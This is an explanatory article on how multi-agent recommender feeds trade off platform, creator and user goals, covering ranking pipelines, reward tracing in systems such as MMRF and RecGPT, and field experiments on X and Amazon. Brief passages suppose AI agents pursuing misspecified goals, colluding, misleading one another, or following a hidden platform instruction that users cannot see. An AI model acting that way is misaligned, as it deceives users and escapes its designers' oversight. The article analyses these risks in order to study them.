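# Whose goals a multi-agent recommender serves: aligning platform, creator and user incentives

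## What a multi-agent feed is and whom it can serve

A recommender is a system that selects and orders content for a user, and a feed is the stream of items it produces. TikTok, Facebook Reels and X's For You page work this way. A platform may hold millions of videos and show a user a few dozen in a sitting, so the recommender largely determines what people watch and which creators find an audience.

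Some recommenders consist of several agents, meaning components or programs that each choose actions to serve a goal someone has given them. Many are language models, but *The Future is Agentic* (Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) also counts classical ranking models, rule-based controllers and human-review modules. The paper defines a multi-agent recommender as a set of agents, a shared environment that holds the item catalogue and the users' feedback, and a protocol by which the agents communicate. The definition does not include an agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. In a feed, that could be the user who watches, the creator who uploads or the platform that runs the system.

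### From upload to screen

Suppose a little-known creator uploads a short video about repairing a bicycle. Nobody has watched it, so the platform has no data for predicting who would like it. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) explains why the problem persists: a video with no exposure collects no reactions, so it continues to get no exposure. The problem is worse at the scale of YouTube, where creators upload more than 500 hours of video every minute.

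According to *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a Facebook Reels video counts as cold-start content until 10,000 users have seen it. Those early showings provide little data, because only about 1% of recommendations earn a like. If the system relies on a single estimate of a video's appeal and that estimate is too low, it never shows the video and never gets the data to correct the error. The paper instead uses Thompson sampling, in which the system randomly draws one plausible model of how users respond to content, then picks the videos that do best under that model. Estimates for a video with little data vary widely from draw to draw, so the system sometimes shows it. In a live test on Reels, the method increased both traffic to new videos and the rates at which people liked and finished them.

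Once the bicycle video has a record, it competes with everything else. *A Survey of Large Language Model Empowered Agents for Recommendation and Search* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual pipeline into matching, ranking and re-ranking. Matching, which most engineers call retrieval, cuts millions of items to hundreds with a calculation that takes little compute. To find posts from accounts a user does not follow, X uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. The bicycle video passes this stage for people whose history resembles that of its earlier viewers and drops out for most others.

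Heavier models then predict what this particular user would do with each surviving candidate. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists the main predictions. They include how long the user will watch, whether the user will finish or like the reel, whether the user will keep watching reels afterwards, and whether the user will hide it or ask for less of its kind. The platform has to turn these predictions into one number. X does it with a weighted sum:

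$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight X gives that action. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

Changing the weights can change which video ranks higher, even if the predictions about the user stay the same. Suppose the bicycle video has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a report, while a video of a street fight has a 12% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a report. If a like counts +1 and a report −10, the bicycle video scores 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 and the fight 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. If a report counts only −1, the fight scores higher, 0.11 to 0.099.

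Re-ranking adjusts the resulting order for other requirements, which Zhang and colleagues say include diversity, fairness, freshness and business goals. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and, after selection, removes spam and gore. The number of items that reach each stage varies widely between systems. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a first cut to about 1,000 videos and a scored list of 200. The platform in *A Model-based Multi-Agent Personalized Short-Video Recommender System* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) ranks 400 candidates and shows six.

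Some newer systems try to replace this cascade with one generative model, which generates the next item's identifier much as a language model generates the next word. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a prominent one called OneRec. One reason for the change, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), was that hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the platform had entered Kuaishou's feed at various stages. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) similarly criticizes cascades in general because each stage typically has its own objective. A video can therefore fail because of a goal that isn't in the final scoring formula.

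The cascade has proved hard to eliminate, though. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most generative recommenders still only supply candidates to a separate ranker. It also cites OneRec's own online test, in which time spent in the app matched the old pipeline (+0.01%) when users saw the model's top choices directly. When a separate reward model picked from the 512 candidates OneRec generated, time in the app rose by 0.54%. So a second component makes the final choice even in OneRec, and Kuaishou judged the result by time spent in the app.

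### Three ways to divide the work among agents

One design uses several ranking agents trained on different signals. Zhou and colleagues, for example, combine an agent that maximises watch time with helper agents trained on signals such as likes, follows and comments.

A different design gives language models separate roles. The standard example is *MACRec* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), built at Tsinghua University. A manager breaks the task into parts. At each step it reasons about what is still missing, then either gives the final answer or calls another agent and reads the reply. Analysts study the user and the items, with access to a database of profiles and a record of past interactions. A searcher looks up outside information, for instance on Wikipedia, and summarises it. A reflector reviews the manager's previous attempt and points out faults, such as a missing item in the ranking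 or a failure to consider the few films the user had rated highly. When the user is chatting instead of browsing, a task interpreter first condenses the conversation into a clear instruction.

In the paper's worked example, a user who likes *Schindler's List* asks for similar historical films. The interpreter restates the request, the manager has the searcher look once for films about history and once for films like *Schindler's List*, and the manager then recommends *Amistad*. Wang and colleagues use different combinations of the same agents to predict ratings, rank the next item and explain recommendations. They demonstrate the design but report no accuracy tests, so the paper is not evidence that dividing the work among agents improves the results. Maragheh and Deldjoo compared multi-agent designs with a single call to a language model in a pilot on Amazon shopping histories. On representative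 samples, no alternative beat the single call on one measure without losing on another. Extra agents helped mainly with users whose histories were very diverse.

All of MACRec's agents work on whatever task the manager receives. If a platform added a line to the manager's instructions that favoured its own films, the analysts, searcher and reflector would still cooperate, and the user would see a plausible recommendation but not the added instruction.

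Agents can also act for different parties. *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders* (Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues, 2026), a survey by four Google employees, proposes research on an agent that would run on the user's device. It would learn from viewing data that never leaves the device and deal with the platform's agents in the interest of the user's privacy and well-being. Earlier work also gave users and items their own agents, but Wang and colleagues note that its purpose was to simulate behaviour. An agent that acts for the user changes the problem, because it and the platform's agents have different principals and may have reason to bargain, withhold information or mislead.

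### The principal-agent problem

Delegation can lead to what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which an agent has different goals from its principal and knows or does things the principal cannot observe. Both conditions matter. For example, a taxi driver who charges by the mile can take a longer route than necessary in a city the passenger does not know. The driver would have no reason to do this for a flat fare, and a passenger with a map would notice.

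A user who opens a feed delegates the choice of what to watch. The user wants content worth the time, while the platform wants attention, return visits and revenue. X's released code, for example, includes a module that places advertisements in the feed. These goals overlap a great deal, since a user who finds nothing good will leave, but they conflict when people watch or react to things they would rather not have seen. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's ranking treats outrage as interest. The user can't easily detect this, because the feed shows six videos but not the 394 rejected candidates or the weights used to reject them.

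The platform also lacks information. It records what people do, which gives only faint clues to what they think of an evening's viewing. Asking them doesn't fully solve this, because cognitive biases keep people from stating their preferences reliably, according to *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, by the Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023). The paper treats feeds as a case for mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for self-interested parties with private information. If the paper is right, even a well-meaning platform would get some recommendations wrong, so poor recommendations are only weak evidence of bad intentions.

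The platform and the creator each delegate to the other. The creator relies on the platform to find an audience and cannot check how hard it tried. The bicycle video may flop because nobody wants bicycle repair, because the video is poor, or because fifty others cover the same ground. Boutilier and colleagues observe that each cause calls for a different response and that the platform can usually tell them apart far better than the creator can. The platform relies on creators to make things, without knowing their skills, their costs or what they might have made instead. Creators want exposure and the benefits it brings, such as income or standing. The platform wants a catalogue that keeps users coming, and it has no particular reason to care which creator supplies it.

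Boutilier and colleagues use a small example to show how far the parties' interests can coincide over time. Eight users each request one item per period from one of two creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who draws fewer than four users leaves. If the recommender gives everyone their best match, the second creator draws only three users and leaves, and from then on those three get content they like much less. If it instead sends the second creator one of the five, a user who is almost indifferent between the two, both creators stay and the three users keep getting content they like. The user who was moved gets a slightly worse match, and the first creator loses one viewer. The example shows that serving each user's immediate preference can leave users as a group worse off, though it assumes that the recommender knows everyone's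 tastes and that nobody behaves strategically, which no real platform can count on.

The bicycle video's first showings involve the same trade-off. The creator benefits immediately, while the early viewers risk being shown a video that doesn't interest them. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) acknowledges that trying out new items may reduce engagement in the short term, but cites studies in which it widened the pool of good content and later benefited users.

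Creators and users have no agreement with each other, yet users depend on creators' honesty. A user decides whether to open a video by looking at its title and first image, and only the creator knows whether the rest matches them. Creators benefit from misleading titles if exposure depends on clicks, but they have more reason to satisfy viewers if it depends on whether those viewers come back. The platform chooses this measure, so it largely controls how closely the interests of creators and users match.

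The last pair is the designer and the internal agent, meaning one of the platform's own components. The agent has no financial or career interests, but its goal can still differ from the designer's. The training signal or written instruction may fail to capture what the designer meant, and even with a correct signal, an agent can learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. The designer can log everything the agent outputs, which no user or creator can do, but can seldom tell from a log why a model ranked one video above another. Ranganathan and colleagues warn that a subordinate agent may pursue its secondary measure at the expense of the main one, that errors may pass unnoticed to downstream agents, and that a language model may interpret a prompt differently from the developer who wrote it. Maragheh and Deldjoo list collusion between agents as another open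 problem.

### Two questions inside "incentive alignment"

"Incentive alignment" can mean that all the agents in a system work towards the system's goal, which is the designer's problem, or that the goal is good for users. Engineers can solve the designer's problem completely without making the goal good for users. They can use logs and experiments inside the system to check whether the agents work towards its goal, but to judge the goal itself they need some standard of user welfare, meaning how good the recommendations are for the person who receives them. The system's own objective cannot provide that standard.

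The survey by Ranganathan and colleagues mainly addresses the first question and takes the system's main objective as given throughout. Its passage on incentive alignment warns that agents with different objectives, such as watch time and likes, may come into conflict. It calls for coordination mechanisms, perhaps auctions or contracts, that lead subordinate agents to cooperate "truthfully and robustly toward the global system objective". One of its proposed tests is whether a helper trained on follows improves watch time. Among the failures it lists for systems with a central coordinator is that helpers may work against each other and harm the main objective.

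Suppose one agent filters out videos that people dislike but keep watching, and does it so well that watch time falls. Under the survey's test this agent is misaligned, though a user might well think it is the only component that serves their interests. Better coordination would correct the misalignment and make the feed worse for that user.

The survey recommends measuring whether people feel in control of their feed and trust it over time, and it expresses hope for recommenders that achieve better outcomes than short-term measures like watch time allow. But it offers no procedure for choosing the global objective or for detecting when a well-coordinated system has the wrong one.

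Boutilier and colleagues come closer to answering the second question with what economists call a social choice function, a rule that scores each possible outcome based on the interests of everyone affected. To write one down, a designer has to state how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for another. A platform that never writes one down still makes these trades through its weights and the goals of its separate stages. The function does not determine which trades are right, and Boutilier and colleagues argue from impossibility results such as Arrow's theorem that in general it cannot. In their eight-user example, a rule that adds up the users' benefits favours sending the indifferent user to the second creator, but a rule that gave enough weight to the first creator's loss of a viewer would not favour this.

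## Tracing what each agent in a feed is rewarded for

Someone with access to a feed's design can use the following procedure to identify most of its tradeoffs between users' interests and the platform's, even if nobody wrote them down.

1. List the agents. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Recommendation Paradigms*, offer a usable test: an agent acts and gets feedback in a closed loop, engineers can evaluate it separately, and its way of deciding can change. A fixed rule fails this test but may still determine what people see, so it belongs on the list too.
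2. Record each agent's reward and who chose it.
3. Find the agent whose output fixes the final order.
4. Follow the influence between agents. It can travel as an instruction in a prompt or as a gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters to raise some quantity. If training adjusts a "likes" agent so as to raise watch time, that agent works at least partly for watch time, whatever its name.
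5. Change or remove one reward, retrain, and compare what the feed shows.

Code and documents are enough for every step except the last, which needs an experiment. Auditors outside the company usually have neither the code nor the documents, so they must work from what the feed shows.

### Watch time at the top of MMRF

The short-video ranker that Zhou and colleagues described in 2024, called MMRF, is a good case because its equations are public. It treats a session, meaning one visit with several requests for videos, as a series of decisions. At request $t$ every agent receives the same state $s_t$: the user's profile and history, the context of the request, and the features of the candidate videos. The action of agent $i$ is a list of scores, one per candidate. Each agent then gets its own reward $r_t^i$, such as likes, follows or comments. Agent $N$ gets watch time, and the system as a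 whole maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t^N$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later requests count for less. Only agent $N$'s reward appears in the sum. The platform made this choice: Zhou and colleagues call watch time its main goal and the other responses auxiliary.

The agents exchange information before they score anything. Each one condenses the state into a list of numbers $h_t^i$ and receives a blend of the others' lists:

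$$e_t^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_v h_t^j), \qquad \alpha_j \propto \exp\left((W_k h_t^j)^\top W_q h_t^i\right)$$

All agents share the learned matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The weight $\alpha_j$ is large when agent $j$'s list matches agent $i$'s query. This is the attention mechanism used in language models. Each auxiliary agent uses its own list and its blend to score the candidates. The watch-time agent produces the final ranking from its own list, all the blends and the auxiliary agents' finished scores.

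So a predicted like is only an input to the watch-time agent. If people tend to like bicycle-repair videos and then stop watching to fix their bicycles, the watch-time agent can learn to count a high like score against a video. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest the attention weights as one measure of how the agents contribute, but a weight measures only how much information passes, not whether a predicted like pushes the video up or down.

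Training ties the auxiliary agents to watch time more directly. Each agent has a critic $Q_i$, which estimates the future total of that agent's own reward, and an actor with parameters $\theta_i$, which produces the scores. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with the reward that arrived plus its estimate for the next request. An auxiliary actor receives two updates:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_i} Q_N(s_t, \pi_\Theta(s_t)) \qquad \text{(main goal)}$$

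$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta_i \, \nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i(s_t, \pi_{\theta_i}(s_t)) \qquad \text{(own goal)}$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the agent's own scoring and $\pi_\Theta$ is the final scoring that all the agents produce together. The own-goal update makes the follow agent better at earning follows. The main-goal update changes the same parameters so that whatever the follow agent passes on earns more watch time. The rule does not train the watch-time agent to earn follows. An auxiliary agent's training can affect the watch-time agent only by changing the attention matrices, which all agents use. Zhou and colleagues give no values for the step sizes $\eta$ and $\beta_i$, so readers can't tell from the paper which goal influences the auxiliary agents more.

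A trace also has to include MMRF's simulator, which ranks nothing but supplies part of every agent's reward from predicted user responses. Users respond only to the six videos they see, so MMRF samples about a quarter of the unseen ones and uses the simulator to predict how the user would have responded. It runs two versions of the predictor and increases the simulated reward when they disagree. This bonus for uncertainty is meant to encourage exploration of videos with little data.

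### What the tests of MMRF measured

For the online test, Zhou and colleagues split users at random into groups, trained the models for a month, froze them and compared the following day's use. Compared with the existing supervised ranker, MMRF raised watch time by 0.55%, videos viewed per session by 0.54%, follows by 1.45% and comments by 1.28%. TSCAC, a constrained method, gained less on all four. The paper gives no margins of error. A chart shows MMRF's lead over ten days, but that is too short to tell whether people come to regret the extra time or gradually stop using the app.

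The result does support the design's premise that other responses need not compete with watch time, since someone who writes a comment usually stays on the video while writing it. The offline tests, which use logged sessions to estimate how a different ranker would have done, gave more mixed results. In one variant, Zhou and colleagues simply concatenated the agents' information instead of combining it with an attention mechanism. On a public dataset from a video app, the full system beat this variant on the main goal, watch time (11.54 against 11.03), and also on follows and comments, but it did worse on two auxiliary goals, earning about 7% fewer likes and 8% fewer long views.

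Zhou and colleagues also tested a Pareto method on the same dataset. This method looks for a balance where no response can improve without another getting worse. It achieved 15% less watch time than MMRF (9.79 against 11.54) and drew 11% fewer "hate" responses, the dataset's label for explicit dislike (2.485 against 2.795 in 10,000). Zhou and colleagues mark the Pareto method down because "it does not satisfy our main goal", but a platform whose main goal was to avoid hated videos would have ranked it above MMRF.

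I would not read much into the difference in hate responses. It is about three in 100,000, again reported without margins of error, and MMRF did better than a model that imitated the logged ranker, whose figure was 3.313. More importantly, neither watch time nor hate responses measure users' welfare. Users may have enjoyed the lost watch time or regretted it, and most people who dislike a video scroll past it without responding.

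### Changing a signal in a live feed

Zhou and colleagues tested removing the attention mechanism and the simulated feedback, but they did not test removing a reward. The closest published experiment is from Kuaishou. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces a hand-set scoring formula with a single model that learns to combine predictions of watch time, likes, follows, comments and forwards. It isn't a multi-agent system, but the question is still how each signal affects the feed.

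The model's training signal for an interaction, such as a follow, is the predicted chance of that interaction divided by the predicted watch time. He et al. explain why with the example of a user who has 20 seconds to spend. One video lasts 20 seconds and has a 0.8 chance of an interaction, another lasts 10 seconds with a 0.7 chance, and a third lasts 5 seconds with a 0.4 chance. Ranking by chance per video fills the session with the 20-second video and yields 0.8 expected interactions, while ranking by chance per second puts the two shorter videos first and yields at least 1.1.

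They then changed the signals one at a time in live tests. All figures are relative to the old formula:

| Version | Watch time | Likes | Follows | Comments | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +1.5% | +0.4% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +0.3% |
| Interactions counted per video, not per second | +1.4% | −1.6% | −7.9% | −6.7% | −10.8% |
| No training on users' actual reactions | +1.3% | −0.5% | −1.5% | −1.2% | −1.4% |

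Watch time barely differs between the versions, so a team that tracked only watch time would have approved all three. The usual offline checks would also have missed the problem. The per-video version agreed better than the old formula with the predicted likes and follows, but actual likes and follows fell in the live feed. An offline check based on chance per second did rank it below the old formula, but He and colleagues devised that check because live results had contradicted the usual ones. This is a good reason to run the last step of the procedure on real traffic where possible.

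### A language-model system on Taobao

Much of the newer work on agents in recommenders consists of design proposals. Hu and colleagues, at Alibaba's international commerce group, propose AgenticRS, a system in which most agents earn "inner" rewards for doing their own job well, while coordinating agents earn "outer" rewards tied to business objectives. A companion paper, *AgenticRS-Architecture* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds agents that redesign, train and deploy the ranking agents. Its worked example ends when an agent has submitted the training jobs for a method taken from a published paper, and neither paper reports a test on users.

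The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, describes language-model agents at work on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. The first steps of the procedure give this list:

| Component | What it does | Goal or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turns the user's history, the weather and current events into personas, such as a fashion expert | Personas that complement one another |
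| Experts | Propose product descriptions, one persona each | Match the categories the user goes on to interact with |
| Arbiter | Picks the final descriptions | Relevance, consistency with the user's profile, specificity, existence of the product |
| Judge | Grades descriptions and supplies part of the experts' reward | Agreement with human annotators |
| Exposure rule | Decides which matching products to show | Click revenue, with a floor under sales revenue |

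An expert earns its accuracy reward only if its descriptions also pass minimum scores for quality, variety and length, and otherwise earns nothing. The quality score comes from a model trained on the judge's grades, so it reflects the standards of the platform and its annotators rather than the shopper's.

The exposure rule is easy to overlook because the report puts it in an appendix. It gives each product the score

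$$h_i = s_i + \alpha (o_i - \bar{o}) + r$$

and shows the product if $h_i$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Here $s_i$ is predicted click revenue, $o_i$ is predicted sales revenue, $\bar{o}$ is the average of $o_i$ over the candidates, and $r$ adjusts for how many products the platform wants to show. The factor $\alpha$ rises above zero when the floor under sales revenue is binding.

Suppose $\bar{o} = 4$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $r = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. A cardigan with $s = 0.90$ and $o = 6$ scores 1.10 and appears, while a skin lotion with $s = 1.05$ and $o = 2$ scores 0.85 and does not. If the platform dropped the floor, $\alpha$ would be zero and, other things equal, the lotion would appear instead of the cardigan. The report includes no live test of this, though one would be simple to run.

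The components also influence each other differently here than in MMRF. The planner instructs the experts through the personas, but the exposure rule does not train the experts and only filters the results their work produces. Even if the experts described a shopper's needs perfectly, the shopper would still see only the profitable part of those results, and retraining the experts would not change that.

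In a two-week test against the previous version, with 1% of traffic in each group, RecGPT-V2 raised product-page views by 3.64% and the value of goods ordered by 3.39% in the product grid. The share of recommended items that were new to the user rose by 11.46%. The report cites this as evidence against filter bubbles, but users don't necessarily want the new items. In the mixed feed, retention rose by 0.04% at 14 days and 0.05% at 30 days, though the report doesn't explain how a two-week test produced a 30-day figure.

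The successor keeps the planner and the experts and adds a lasting memory of each user. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) says the system is meant to serve "what every user truly needs" and cites as evidence a 1.00% rise in click-through rate and a 3.97% rise in the value of goods sold.

### When agents write the rewards

Recording who chose a reward is harder when another agent chose it. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that modify YouTube's video ranker, including its reward formula. One agent searches the logs for signals that correlate with engagement, rewrites the formula and scores the result with a proxy, such as how well the new model's predictions match long watches. A second agent uses what the paper calls "north star" metrics to choose which candidates go to live tests. Engineers supply the initial idea and review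 the final numbers.

One launched change multiplied the old reward by a new factor indicating whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. The paper names neither metric. It describes the target as long-term user satisfaction in some places and as business metrics in others, without showing that the two coincide. A trace of a system like this needs a date, because the reward may be different next month, and must also cover the metrics used to choose among rewards.

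Meta left the choice of objective to its engineers when it used agents to improve the ranking of search suggestions. Li, Liang and Raj (2026) report in *MLE Agents* that an earlier objective, based only on predicting clicks, had rewarded the agent for getting obvious results right, and the gains did not reliably carry over to live use. The engineers replaced it with a weighted sum of two prediction errors, 0.3 for clicks and 0.7 for what people do afterwards, because this had tracked online engagement better. The agent's best model raised the number of searches by 0.23% but also made the page slower to appear. The objective did not include this delay, so the agent had no reason to avoid it.

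*SR-Agent* (2026) allows its agent only a bounded set of adjustments after an online shop's main ranking. This makes the agent less flexible but lets people audit its changes.

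## What real feeds show when platform, creator and user goals conflict

Researchers have recorded what several large platforms show in their feeds, changed the feeds for some users, and asked those users what they thought. The companies sometimes helped.

A poor recommendation can come from a prediction error or from conflicting goals. Suppose a recommender shows someone a video of a street fight because it predicts that they will watch to the end. If they scroll past, the model made a prediction error, which is bad for both the user and the platform, and more data should fix it. If they watch to the end and wish they hadn't, the prediction was right but the recommender's goal conflicts with the user's, and a more accurate model would show them more fights.

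Few of the companies involved describe their feeds as multi-agent. This matters little for the methods, because a screen recording looks the same whether one model or twenty agents chose the items. The same conflicts should appear in multi-agent feeds where the agent that sets the final order optimizes for engagement, as the watch-time agent in MMRF does, though the effects may differ in size. Experiments run from outside the platform can't show which agent caused a result.

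### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the algorithmic feed on Twitter, now X, with a chronological one. They recruited 806 US users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

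Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the ratings vary). Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 SD. The differences in tone were larger. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political ones, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading them, readers felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and angrier, but also slightly happier.

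Engagement ranking gave users a little more of what they said they wanted, except in politics. The political result looks like a real conflict of goals, because Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, the kind of behaviour it was built to produce. Some of the gap could still be prediction error. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, and it may be harder to predict which of those accounts a user wants to hear from on politics. An average over all political tweets can't distinguish a conflict of goals from prediction error.

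Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their set of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, apparently because readers did not mind them.

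Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many tweets tied. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, sharply reduced hostile content and did not tilt the feed further towards the reader's own side. At least in this small pool, a designer could reduce hostility without overruling any preference that users had stated.

The simulation had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them already selected for engagement. But a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and they rated every tweet, including ones they might have scrolled past.

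### Switching the algorithm on and off

A reaction to one tweet may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a seven-week experiment in the summer of 2023. They paid active US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which they assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed it. About three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their old setting:

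| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. The engagement result confirms that the algorithm holds people's attention. The posts it selected averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed. It showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often.

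Users' satisfaction with their lives barely changed in either direction, though this measure may be too broad to detect the effect of a better or worse feed. The result is not evidence that X's algorithm made its users miserable or that the extra engagement reflected a real benefit.

The political shift was modest but covered several topics. People who were switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

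It is harder to say whether this is a conflict between X and its users. People whose opinions change have not necessarily lost anything by their own standards, though few open a feed to have their political views changed. The shift also doesn't prove that X's owner wanted it. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. A model that only predicts engagement could favour such content without anyone intending it.

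Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift, probably because people kept following the accounts they had added while it was on. People who gained the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, which is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else in ways the survey missed.

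A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts people follow, but the algorithm helped them choose those accounts. This complicates every comparison with a chronological feed, including the one by Milli and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem. If the algorithm has already led someone to follow angrier accounts, the comparison will understate the algorithm's effect.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. A test that removes an algorithm from long-time users can miss whatever it did to them when they joined, which may explain this result.

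### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one kind of content, whereas replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once. A browser extension intercepted participants' feeds on X, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, while two control groups kept their usual feeds. The 1,256 people who finished the study were US Democrats and Republicans, recruited during the 2024 election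 campaign.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while people who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US partisans. In short surveys inside the feed, the group with fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

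Removing hostile posts did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If this holds on a larger scale, X could show far fewer hostile posts with little loss of engagement, and its goals would conflict with its users' goals less than the anger results suggest.

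The experiment was a weak test of that. The researchers had told participants to use X every day, so we can't tell from the number of visits whether they would have come back on their own. The estimates were also noisy. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in their control group, but even this doubling was not statistically significant. A company that cares about changes of a tenth of a percent would want a far larger trial.

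This set-up resembles a multi-agent feed more than the other experiments do, because X's ranker ordered the feed and a separate component with a different goal revised that order. A week may have been too short for X's ranker to adapt to the revisions. Over a longer period, a component meant to protect users can change the data that the main recommender learns from. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that sent people reminders to go to sleep. The reminders were meant to reduce late-night use, but they increased late-night engagement. They warn that evaluations typically treat such interventions as fixed nudges and ignore that the recommender learns from how people respond.

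In that case the platform itself wanted people to stop watching. If its recommender learned from their responses how to keep them awake, predicting engagement more accurately would not have helped them stop. A designer who adds an agent for users' welfare has to check how every other agent that learns from user behaviour responds to the new agent.

### Items in which the platform has a stake

A platform gains a reason to prefer one creator to another when it owns some of the items or pays less for them.

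Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products. Those companies depend on its search ranking much as creators depend on a feed's ranking. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw when they searched. Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable characteristics. Amazon gave its brands 30% to 60% of the prominence it gave sponsored products, whose sellers pay for their positions.

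Waldfogel's *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* analysed more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's own products ranked 24 positions better on average, after controlling for basic product characteristics. This gap was large compared with the gaps for 142 other popular brands.

Amazon's products may have merits that the researchers couldn't observe, so a better position does not prove favouritism. The result also depends on the measure, since an analysis of how visible products are across Amazon's whole site, instead of in particular searches, found almost no evidence of self-preferencing. In September 2023 the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that forbids a platform to favour its own products. Soon afterwards Amazon's advantage shrank from about 30 positions. This is stronger evidence of favouritism, because the quality of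 Amazon's products is unlikely to have dropped at that moment, so Amazon could probably choose to remove at least part of the advantage.

Researchers can also compare how items perform once people have seen them. Suppose two products take turns in tenth place, and Amazon's sells 80 units a day there while a rival's sells 100. If the ranking were designed only to maximize sales, Amazon's product should have been lower. This test doesn't require measuring every merit in advance, but it can't establish a motive, because a model that mistakenly overestimated how well Amazon's products would sell would produce the same gap.

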